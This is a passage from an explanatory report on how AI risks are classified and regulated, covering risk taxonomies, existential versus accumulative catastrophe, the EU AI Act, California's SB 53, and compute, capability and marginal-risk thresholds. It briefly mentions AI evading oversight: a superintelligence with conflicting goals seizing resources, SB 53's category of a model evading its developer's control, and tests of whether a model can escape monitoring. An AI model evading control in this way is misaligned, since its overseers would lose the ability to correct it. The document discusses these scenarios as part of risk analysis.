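This subdomain includes three distinct problems. Agents can fail to coordinate even when they want the same thing. In one experiment, driving models blocked the road in 77.5% of scenarios because some had been trained on American customs for giving way to emergency vehicles and others on Indian customs. Agents with different goals can come into conflict, for example over shared resources. Agents can also collude, perhaps by learning that they all earn more if none cuts prices.

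Each agent might be safe on its own, so a list of failures by single systems could miss harms that agents cause together. Suppose the furniture maker had used the 2024 list to check its timber-buying agent. It would have found entries on fraud, privacy and unreliable software, but it might never have considered that its agent and its rivals' agents could learn to hold down timber prices together.

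The broad categories have been stable. The Repository grew from 43 frameworks in August 2024 to 74 in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), and the 31 extra frameworks brought hundreds of new entries but only one new subdomain. This is fairly good evidence that the list covers the risks people write about, but much weaker evidence that it covers what AI might do, because the writers read each other's work and can all overlook the same risk.

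A new category can also contain many distinct risks. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, looked only at harm that interacting agents might do to large parts of society. In one of their two scenarios, agents trading electricity in a smart grid might all rush to buy or sell at once, or tacitly collude. In the other, agents in a welfare system end up scoring citizens, though no one designed them to. Even within this narrow scope, the researchers found risks that earlier work on interacting agents had not considered, and they argue that such risks depend on the field in which the agents work.

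### Taxonomies from real incidents

Most of the frameworks draw on literature or expert opinion. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li et al., 2025) instead draws on 499 publicly reported incidents, which it sorts by the type of harm, how it happened and who suffered it.

In the MIT coding, their scheme covers 15 of the 24 subdomains, nearly twice the average. It includes discrimination, false information, fraud, overreliance and damage to creative work. It omits AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, multi-agent risks, competitive dynamics and governance failure. Chin, who started from catastrophes that the literature discusses, covers competitive dynamics and AI pursuing its own goals, but none of the subdomains on discrimination or misinformation.

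*Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a smaller scheme based on 135 incidents, has similar gaps. It covers six subdomains, none of which concerns an AI's own goals or dangerous capabilities.

This difference comes partly from what reporters can see. A newspaper can report that a chatbot gave someone bad advice, but a race between companies is the background to many incidents rather than an incident itself. The rest of the difference arises because incidents show what older systems have already done, while the literature includes harms from systems that do not exist yet. The Medicare breach happened the year after Li and colleagues published their scheme, and it fits best in one of the subdomains that their 499 incidents did not cover.

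Each method corrects the other's weakness, because an incident proves that a category of harm is real, and the literature can identify a category before anyone is harmed. For a company choosing between them, the incident scheme is probably better if its product is a customer service chatbot, and the catastrophe scheme if its product is an agent with access to a laboratory.

### Checklists and false completeness

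A long, numbered list can make people think that nothing is missing. The MIT team has warned that the Repository may omit risks because they are new, because they belong to one specialised field, or because the researchers were biased, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. The Repository also excludes documents not in English and taxonomies for a single industry.

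Slattery and colleagues are less cautious when they recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for "ensuring comprehensive risk consideration before deployment". They also suggest that organisations could show due diligence by recording how they deal with each relevant subdomain. A company could do that for every item, appear diligent and feel secure, and still overlook what eventually goes wrong.

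An incomplete list is still usually better than no list. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios, although they note that a growing number of taxonomies is available. For a company with no list, 24 prompts are a large improvement. Neil Thompson, one of the Repository's creators, told ITPro that the team planned to use it to find shortcomings in how organisations respond, such as everyone working on one risk and neglecting others of similar importance.

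The MIT AI Risk Initiative has already compared AI governance documents with research frameworks, which required a shared set of categories. It used a language model to rate a collection of governance documents against the subdomains. AI welfare and multi-agent risks were among the least covered subdomains in both the documents and the frameworks.

A common vocabulary also prevents simple misunderstandings. "Privacy" can mean that a model should not leak its training data or that a government should not spy on its citizens. The Repository puts leaks under privacy and puts surveillance under malicious actors, so two people who use its terms know that they are discussing different problems. But shared labels need maintenance. In the published paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*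 swaps the two numbers. The AI Incident Database still describes the taxonomy as having 23 subdomains.

Analysts can partly test how complete a list of risk types is. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a type nobody has recorded. It divides the number of types that have appeared exactly once by the total number of incidents. If 25 types had appeared only once in a collection of 500 incidents, the estimated chance of a new type in the next incident would be about 5%. This assumes that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones, but a new generation of agents could change that mix.

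The estimated chance of seeing a new type of incident also depends on how finely the analyst divides the incidents. With seven broad domains, every type would probably have appeared many times, and the estimate would be zero. If the analyst recorded the exact product, victim and sequence of events, almost every incident would be the only one of its type, and the estimate would be close to 100%.

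## Where technical, social and existential risks overlap

A single chain of events can involve technical, social and existential risks, because these common labels describe different aspects of a harm. "Technical" describes where the harm starts, which is in a fault such as a model failing on unfamiliar data. "Social" describes whom it affects, such as people who face discrimination or lose their jobs. "Existential" describes how large it is, and applies to threats to humanity's whole future.

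Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) observes that writers usually separate social from existential risks by how far a harm reaches and whether people can recover from it. In 2023, for example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

### From a misread letter to a loss of control

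Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to decide 500,000 disability claims a year. After an update, the system misreads some scanned medical letters and wrongly refuses 2% of claims.

| What happens | Who is affected | How large the harm is | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update makes the system misread letters | Nobody yet | None yet | Technical |
| The system refuses 10,000 valid claims a year | Claimants and their families | Serious, but mostly repairable | Social |
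| Appeals pile up, so the agency lets the system decide those too and lays off the officials who used to | Anyone who may need benefits | Takes years to reverse | Social, or loss of control |
| Most governments hand over taxes, courts and armies in the same way and can never take them back | Everyone, including future generations | Permanent | Existential |

By the third stage, parliament can still change the rules for disability benefits, but no official knows how to check whether the system follows them. The last stage is far less likely, because it depends on many governments making similar mistakes.

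The fault is also only one of the causes. Even if engineers had fixed it within a week, the agency might still have replaced its officials to save money. Calling the whole chain of events "technical" would draw attention to the update and away from the layoffs.

### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The paper classifies risks by scope, from a single person to almost all future generations, and by severity, from imperceptible to crushing, with existential risks at the top of both scales. Neither scale measures probability, so even a very unlikely event can be an existential risk.

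Extinction is only one of Bostrom's four kinds of existential risk. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest productivity and control over nature it could feasibly achieve. In "flawed realization", it reaches that level, but in an irreparably bad way. In "subsequent ruination", it reaches that level with good prospects and later ruins them.

Bostrom accepts that the seriousness of a risk depends on values. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes, namely peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. Someone who counts only those deaths will see a much bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the wars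 was much bigger, because only the second ends human history. Bostrom estimates that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million times the number lost in the first war.

The word "potential" is also unclear. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tests three meanings on the example of a global dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. If potential means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship hasn't reduced it. If it means the future humanity would get by acting as well as possible, the definition leaves out dictatorships, which are catastrophes partly because nobody expects humanity to act that way. Greaves prefers the future's expected value, which falls sharply under such a dictatorship.

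Someone still has to decide how big a loss counts as "drastic". Greaves's definitions refer to a "large fraction" of the future's value without specifying the fraction. Suppose that a free future was certain before the takeover, and that a free future is worth 100 units, a future under the dictatorship 5, and immediate extinction 0.

| Chance of overthrowing the dictatorship | Best future still possible | Expected value | Share of value lost |
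|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 5.95 | 94% |
| 40% | 100 | 43 | 57% |
| 80% | 100 | 81 | 19% |

An assessor who sets the limit at 50% would count the first two cases as existential catastrophes, while one who sets it at 90% would count only the first. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement. The values of 100 and 5 are also judgements about what makes a future good.

People can even disagree about whether human extinction would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves argues that the replacement of humans by other beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as those beings had the intelligence and capacity for feeling that make humans special. Kasirzadeh's definition refers to the extinction of "humanity", so the same event would count as one.

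### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The "decisive" hypothesis is the more familiar one:

1. A superintelligence with goals that conflict with human ones starts to disrupt the world.
2. It is connected to so much infrastructure that the disruption spreads quickly to almost everything.
3. Nothing pushes back effectively, and each resource the system gains helps it gain more.
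4. The result is a sudden event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

The "accumulative" hypothesis needs no superintelligence:

1. Many different AI systems cause small, local disruptions.
2. Each disruption spreads through particular parts of society, such as financial markets or the news.
3. The disruptions interact and make each other worse.
4. Society gradually loses its ability to correct itself.
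5. A shock then causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals hack smart home devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

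Smaller harms could raise existential risk by making society less able to recover from a major shock. As an invented example, suppose such a shock has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a healthy society would fail to recover from one in 10,000 of them. The yearly chance of permanent collapse is then 1 in 500,000. If smaller harms weaken society until it would fail to recover from one shock in 100, the chance rises to 1 in 5,000. The existential risk is 100 times higher, although the shock is no more likely and none of the smaller harms was existential.

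One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic shows only that a crisis can spread worldwide, not that people can't recover from it. Bostrom notes that one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete global collapse, so anyone who predicts permanent collapse has to explain why they wouldn't. The 2040 story doesn't explain this, which makes its final step the weakest. The earlier steps still support what Kasirzadeh calls a weaker interpretation, in which harms build up to a catastrophe that is not existential.

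Another objection is that nobody could keep track of so many small effects. Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring them and simulating how they interact, but until researchers have tested those simulations, nobody can say how close a society is to collapse.

### Incentives and institutions

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that dividing risks into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before a harm. They added a "structural" perspective on how AI changes people's circumstances and incentives, and how these in turn affect AI.

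AI could change the incentives behind nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. A war could then start without anyone misusing AI, and without any AI system malfunctioning or taking part in the fighting.

The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 shows how incentives can make an AI system less safe. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting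 the self-driving unit.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the risk would have been much the same if one person had behaved differently. A more cautious engineer at Uber would have faced the same pressures. They point out that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Structural risk does not work well as a separate category, because an accident such as the Uber crash can also have structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that a category limited to risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The International AI Safety Report has a similar problem with "systemic risks", which it lists beside malicious use and malfunctions. It is more useful to look for structural causes in every risk, including accidents and misuse.

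### Sociotechnical harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks about harm from algorithms. It defines such harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from using a system in the world. It attributes them to the interaction between technology and existing inequalities of power, and sorts them into five types.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
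|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces unjust beliefs about a group | Searches for first names associated with Black people bring up more adverts that mention arrests |
| Allocative | A system denies a disadvantaged group resources or opportunities | A recruitment tool ranks men's CVs above women's |
| Quality of service | A system works less well for some groups | Speech recognition makes more mistakes with Black speakers |
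| Interpersonal | A system damages relationships or people's control over their lives | A man uses a car's app to follow and harass his former partner |
| Societal | Systems destabilise society or deepen inequality | Automated trading causes a sudden market crash |

About 80% of the sources described more than one type of risk. In one study of speech recognition, the error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. An engineer could report this gap as a technical fault, but it is also a social harm when people have to change how they speak, or lose a job opportunity because software misunderstood their video application. Shelby and colleagues argue that technical changes alone cannot fix such harms, though closing the gap in error rates would remove much of this one.

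Shelby and colleagues also found that societal harms are often indirect and need not come from a single incident. This supports the first step of Kasirzadeh's accumulative argument, that small harms can add up. But Shelby and colleagues do not suggest a point at which a societal harm becomes existential.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, quotes their complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The critics worry that dramatic predictions take attention from people whom AI is already harming. They can cite *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, which says that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, acknowledged catastrophic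 risks while lobbying against many forms of short-term regulation.

Arbel and his co-authors nonetheless call the choice between present and future harms a false one. If governments screened AI systems for discrimination before release, they would also be more likely to catch dangerous ones. Lawmakers could later amend the screening rules instead of starting from nothing. Fear of catastrophe could also win support for regulation from people who don't usually worry about privacy or discrimination. In the benefits example, restoring human appeals would help claimants now and preserve the skills officials would need to take back control.

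In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recorded their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI's existential risks. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Across the experiments, participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how significant they would be.

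In the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones but that both would have a similar impact. Reading about existential risks made people more convinced that AI could cause them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Their rating of the impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, but this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and there was no significant change in the larger third experiment.

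This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about present harms. It doesn't show what years of such coverage would do, or whether governments and charities move money from one problem to another. A charity that spends its whole budget on studying superintelligence can't also investigate biased hiring software, even if its staff care about both.

Campaigners may also do better to focus on present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that people become more concerned when the subject is closer to their own lives, such as jobs, relationships or mental health.

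### Two research fields that seldom engage

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how researchers handle this dispute. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and the figures below come from a later revision. It draws on 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, many of them from leading laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each available paper on how much it engaged with the other field's arguments and how much it combined the two fields' concerns.

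| Approach | Engages with the other field | Combines their concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Little | Much | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Much | Much | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Much | Little | 32 |

Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of the papers. Open confrontation was rare, though ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's view of the problem.

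Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores only record that a paper says little about the other field. Someone writing about noisy sensors may have no reason to discuss it, so the 95.4% figure does not show that researchers are hostile or even indifferent to each other's work. The scores are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

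The comparison of topics better supports the view that present and future risks share causes. Safety and ethics researchers both study misuse, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, models that nobody can explain, and what happens when a system meets data unlike its training data. On that last topic, safety researchers tend to measure how much the system's performance falls, while ethics researchers ask whether it becomes less fair. For the benefits system, safety researchers would count the misread letters, and ethics researchers would check whether some groups' letters were misread more often than others'.

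Remedies can conflict, however. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic text from language models can bias the models against marginalised groups. They recommend studying how the two fields' safeguards affect each other and who is harmed when those safeguards conflict.

### What changes when a risk moves to another category

Some boundaries between technical, social and existential risks depend on facts. Investigators can find out whether an update caused the benefits system's errors, who lost money and whether any official can still decide a claim. Whether a loss of control is permanent is also a factual question, but it may be impossible to answer at the time. Greaves points out that even people living under a new global dictatorship could not be certain that it would last.

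Other boundaries depend on values. Evidence cannot settle how much future generations matter, which futures are desirable or how great a loss must be to count as drastic. Deciding which event started a harm also takes judgement. An engineer may point to a software update and a trade union to layoffs, because each is looking for something they can change.

Moving a risk to another category can change who deals with it and how, even though it does not make the risk more likely or more harmful. If the agency treats the refused claims as a technical problem, engineers will fix the software and close the case. If it treats them as a social problem, it may also compensate claimants and bring back human appeals. A government worried about a permanent loss of control would check whether its departments could still work without AI. A label can also have legal consequences, since the EU's AI Act gives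 "systemic risk" a special meaning.

The distinction between sudden and gradual catastrophes matters for the same reason. For sudden, or "decisive", catastrophes, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For gradual, or "accumulative", ones, she recommends a network of regulators that watch different sectors and share their findings. She warns that risks can build up unnoticed when separate groups handle social and existential risks. The welfare agency could help prevent this by recording where the harm started, whom it affected and how hard it would be to reverse, instead of choosing a single label.

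## What laws and companies use in place of a precise definition

Lawmakers can't wait for specialists to agree on what AI risk is, because companies need to know which products they may sell and on what terms. Laws and company policies therefore rely on things that are easier to establish: what a product is for, how much computation its training took, what it can do in a test, or how it compares with products already on the market. These usually, but not always, correspond to risk.

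### The EU's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, requires transparency about some others and leaves the rest largely alone. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, observes that the Act never defines "high-risk". A system counts as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, or if its use is listed in one of the Act's annexes. Recruitment is listed, so a program that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, however accurate it is.

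A company can use such a list without estimating any probabilities. The list also settles whether a biased hiring program carries any risk, because lawmakers have already decided that it does.

This method works only if a product has a definite use. ChatGPT appeared while the EU was still negotiating the Act, and the same model could write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. Negotiators responded with separate rules for general-purpose models, including extra duties for companies whose models have "systemic risk". These rules classify a model as either having systemic risk or not, with no further tiers.

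Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they harm, or could reasonably be expected to harm, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the companies that build on a model.

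The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that one institution's failure could bring down others and eventually the whole system, as nearly happened in 2008. Carey points out that the AI Act uses it much more broadly. It covers damage that a model does to society, such as weakening democracy, as well as breakdowns that spread from one connected system to another.

"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so whether a model has them depends on how it compares with other models. Suppose the best model of 2025 can help a thief break into a bank's network. If many models can do far more by 2027, the 2025 model no longer has high-impact capabilities, but the thief can still use it to break into the same network.

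The Act also sets a threshold that doesn't depend on how capable the most advanced models are. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Carey, about 25 models had passed this threshold by 2025. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. It can consider factors such as how autonomous the model is and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Carey notes that the Act doesn't explain how to weigh these factors.

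### Named risks and a way to find others

Once a model counts as having systemic risk, its provider still has to know which dangers to look for. The Act leaves much of this to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU developed in 2025 with more than a thousand participants, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups.

The third draft of the Code combined a fixed list with a procedure. It required providers to assess a list of "selected systemic risks" and gave a second list of other types of risk they might add. Like the second draft, it also described features that can make a risk systemic, such as how quickly it escalates, whether it spreads between systems and whether people can reverse it. Providers could compare a danger on neither list with these features, which in effect served as instructions for filling in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category.

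Providers may put their effort into the compulsory part and neglect the optional part. The third draft of the Code moved risks to fundamental rights to the optional list, and Carey sees this as a sign that the Code favours risks engineers can measure.

Company policies also tend to rely on fixed lists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that leading developers named categories such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation but did not establish a process for identifying risks outside them. Only Meta committed to looking for new risks after release. The other developers' omission is serious for general-purpose AI because users often discover what a model can do only after it is released.

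### Leaving providers to define the risk

Carey argues that the Act does more to write uncertainty about systemic risk into law than to reduce it. The companies whose models create the risk help decide what "systemic risk" covers, first by helping to draft the Code and then by choosing how to test their own models.

Carey's other main criticism is of the line between models and systems. Suppose a small company builds a companion chatbot on a model with systemic risk. The model's provider must assess and reduce that risk. The chatbot company generally only has to meet transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated output, unless the chatbot also has a high-risk use. But the chatbot company writes the instructions that make the chatbot flatter lonely users, decides what it remembers and chooses whom to advertise it to. The model's provider therefore has the heaviest duties, even though it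 may know little about how the harm would happen.

Carey gives several good reasons for some of this flexibility. The EU once regulated the mesh of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, because scientists believed this would protect stocks. Experts later questioned taking the larger fish, because this left a poorer breeding stock, but the detailed rule had already made the scientific mistake a legal duty. Similarly, a complete list of AI risks written before ChatGPT would soon have looked out of date. Carey also accepts that heavier duties on every company that builds on a model could overwhelm small businesses.

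This defence is convincing on which risks to study, because the answer changes as scientists learn more. It is much weaker on how much harm is acceptable. Providers may know their models best, but that gives them no special authority to decide what chance of a disaster the public should bear. Their policies on this are also hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify.

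### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, has practical advantages as a legal test. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows for certain what the model will be able to do. Epoch AI also considers compute a useful proxy for capability, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable.

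In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend these thresholds as a first filter. A model above the threshold gets further scrutiny, such as tests and a risk assessment, and the results help determine what safeguards it needs. On this view, it doesn't matter much if the filter catches some harmless models, because the next stage can clear them. But a dangerous model that the filter misses never reaches that stage.

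Evidence of such misses emerged in December 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the figure and attributes it to rapid improvements in algorithms.

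California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI, uses this number. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports a clarification that Anthropic's figure also includes those later stages. If the figure had left them out, Anthropic's models might still have exceeded the legal threshold.

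Most of the year's Claude models therefore appear to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, even though some of them advanced the frontier. A reply to the post points out that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the limit. If any did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under the law and, with high enough revenue, must publish a safety framework. But SB 53 would not require it to publish transparency reports for its smaller models, however capable they are.

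The same model can also have a different status on each side of the Atlantic.

| Operations used in training | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | No presumption of systemic risk, but the Commission can designate the model | Not a frontier model |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Presumption of systemic risk | Frontier model |

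Lowering California's threshold to the EU's would probably cover many of the models it now misses, but only for a time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below the EU's threshold.

Developers keep building larger models, and Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to raise a fixed threshold over time or cope with a large number of qualifying models. Raising it would spare ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones that are as capable as their larger predecessors, so there is also a reason to lower it. American officials had a similar problem in the 1990s when they defined "high-performance computers" by speed, but they only had to keep raising their figure.

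SB 53 addresses part of this problem by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition. The Department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. Developers can tell in advance more easily with a compute threshold than with a capability test, which helps explain why lawmakers chose compute. But the Department can only make recommendations, and the law has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a particular model.

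Other measurements taken during training also have weaknesses. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit, partly because later training can add a great deal of ability without changing the loss. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Anthropic proposes looking at several things together, including what the finished model can do and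 whether it can escape monitoring.

### Capability thresholds

Many developers test finished models against capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A hypothetical policy might set the threshold at half of a group of biology students being able to produce a workable plan for making a dangerous virus with the model's help. If a model reached that threshold, the company would have to protect the weights better and block such requests before releasing it.

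Nuclear regulators set limits on risk itself. In Britain, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An AI developer could not easily apply such a limit to an engineered epidemic, because nobody has the records to estimate its probability. Developers use ability in place of risk because they can measure it, for example by giving students a task and counting how many succeed.

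A threshold used this way leaves out everything outside the laboratory. Suppose one developer offers its model to 2,000 vetted scientists and another offers an equally able model to 200 million members of the public. If one user in 50 million would attempt an attack, the public model would have about four would-be attackers and the restricted one almost certainly none, yet both models cross the threshold at the same point. Ziosi and colleagues also note that without a link to particular accidents, it is harder to justify a safeguard or decide how strong it should be. And since testers can easily underestimate a model, one that stays below the threshold may still have the ability in question.

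Some harms don't begin at a particular level of capability. A hiring program doesn't become discriminatory by getting better at a task, and a welfare system can refuse valid claims because it reads letters badly. Ziosi and colleagues consider capability thresholds poorly suited to such risks, which a performance test may not reveal.

SB 53 ties company thresholds to named harms. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

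- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law is precise about severity but gives no figure for probability, so one company could treat a one-in-a-million chance as "material" while another ignored a one-in-a-thousand chance. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up slowly, however large the total. The law names the harms but leaves large developers to set the thresholds at which a model's abilities could cause them.

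### How a moving baseline hides rising risk

Companies often ask how much risk a model adds to what already exists. This marginal risk is sensible to measure when AI makes an old problem worse. If a chatbot gives the same advice on picking locks as a library book, withholding that advice protects hardly anyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models whose weights anyone can download. Such a model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. The paper warns, however, that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

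How much risk a new model appears to add depends on what it is compared with. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model as the baseline. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy allows the company to consider competitors' models when it justifies a release.

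Suppose the world faces 100 units of some risk a year. Developers then release five models, and each raises the total 10% above its previous level.

| Model | Total risk | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | – |
| First | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 133.1 | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 146.4 | 10% | 46% |
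| Fifth | 161.1 | 10% | 61% |

A policy that allowed each model to be up to 15% riskier than the last would approve all five, although total risk would rise by about 61%. If the policy measured every increase from the original level, it would reject the second model. The same problem could arise if two rival companies took turns releasing models, each truthfully saying that its new model was only slightly riskier than the other's last one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make overall risk grow exponentially, as it does in the table.

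*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. This helps regulators compare different harms, but it doesn't stop small increases from accumulating. The five models add 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3 and 14.6 units, so a limit of 15 units per model would also approve them all. Only a limit on the total, which no single company controls, would prevent this accumulation.

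Each company's reasoning may still be correct. If a rival has already released a similar model, holding back a new one may prevent very little harm. Marginal risk is the risk that one release adds, and companies make a mistake when they treat a small marginal risk as proof that the overall level of risk is safe.

California's SB 53 uses a steadier baseline. It excuses a developer whose model gives out dangerous information if people can get substantially the same information from "a source other than a foundation model", so a rival's chatbot doesn't count. This baseline could still shift. If someone posts a chatbot's dangerous instructions on a public website, a later developer could argue that the website is such a source.

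### Designing products around the categories

Legal categories give companies a reason to keep their products in whichever one costs less. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, claims that developers learn to design systems around regulatory categories. They might split a high-risk product into parts or rename it, without making anyone safer.

The AI Act gives providers some room to avoid its stricter rules, because they describe the intended purpose of their own systems. A company could sell its hiring program as a "career insight tool" and not mention choosing between applicants. But it would also have to keep recruitment out of its advertising, which would make the program harder to sell to employers.

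Paz shows that companies have a motive to do this, and Ziosi and colleagues also regard classification schemes as vulnerable to gaming. This makes the claim plausible, but neither source shows how common the practice is. The Claude figures are weak evidence either way, because a developer might keep its models below 10²⁶ operations to avoid SB 53 or because it had found a way to train them with less compute.

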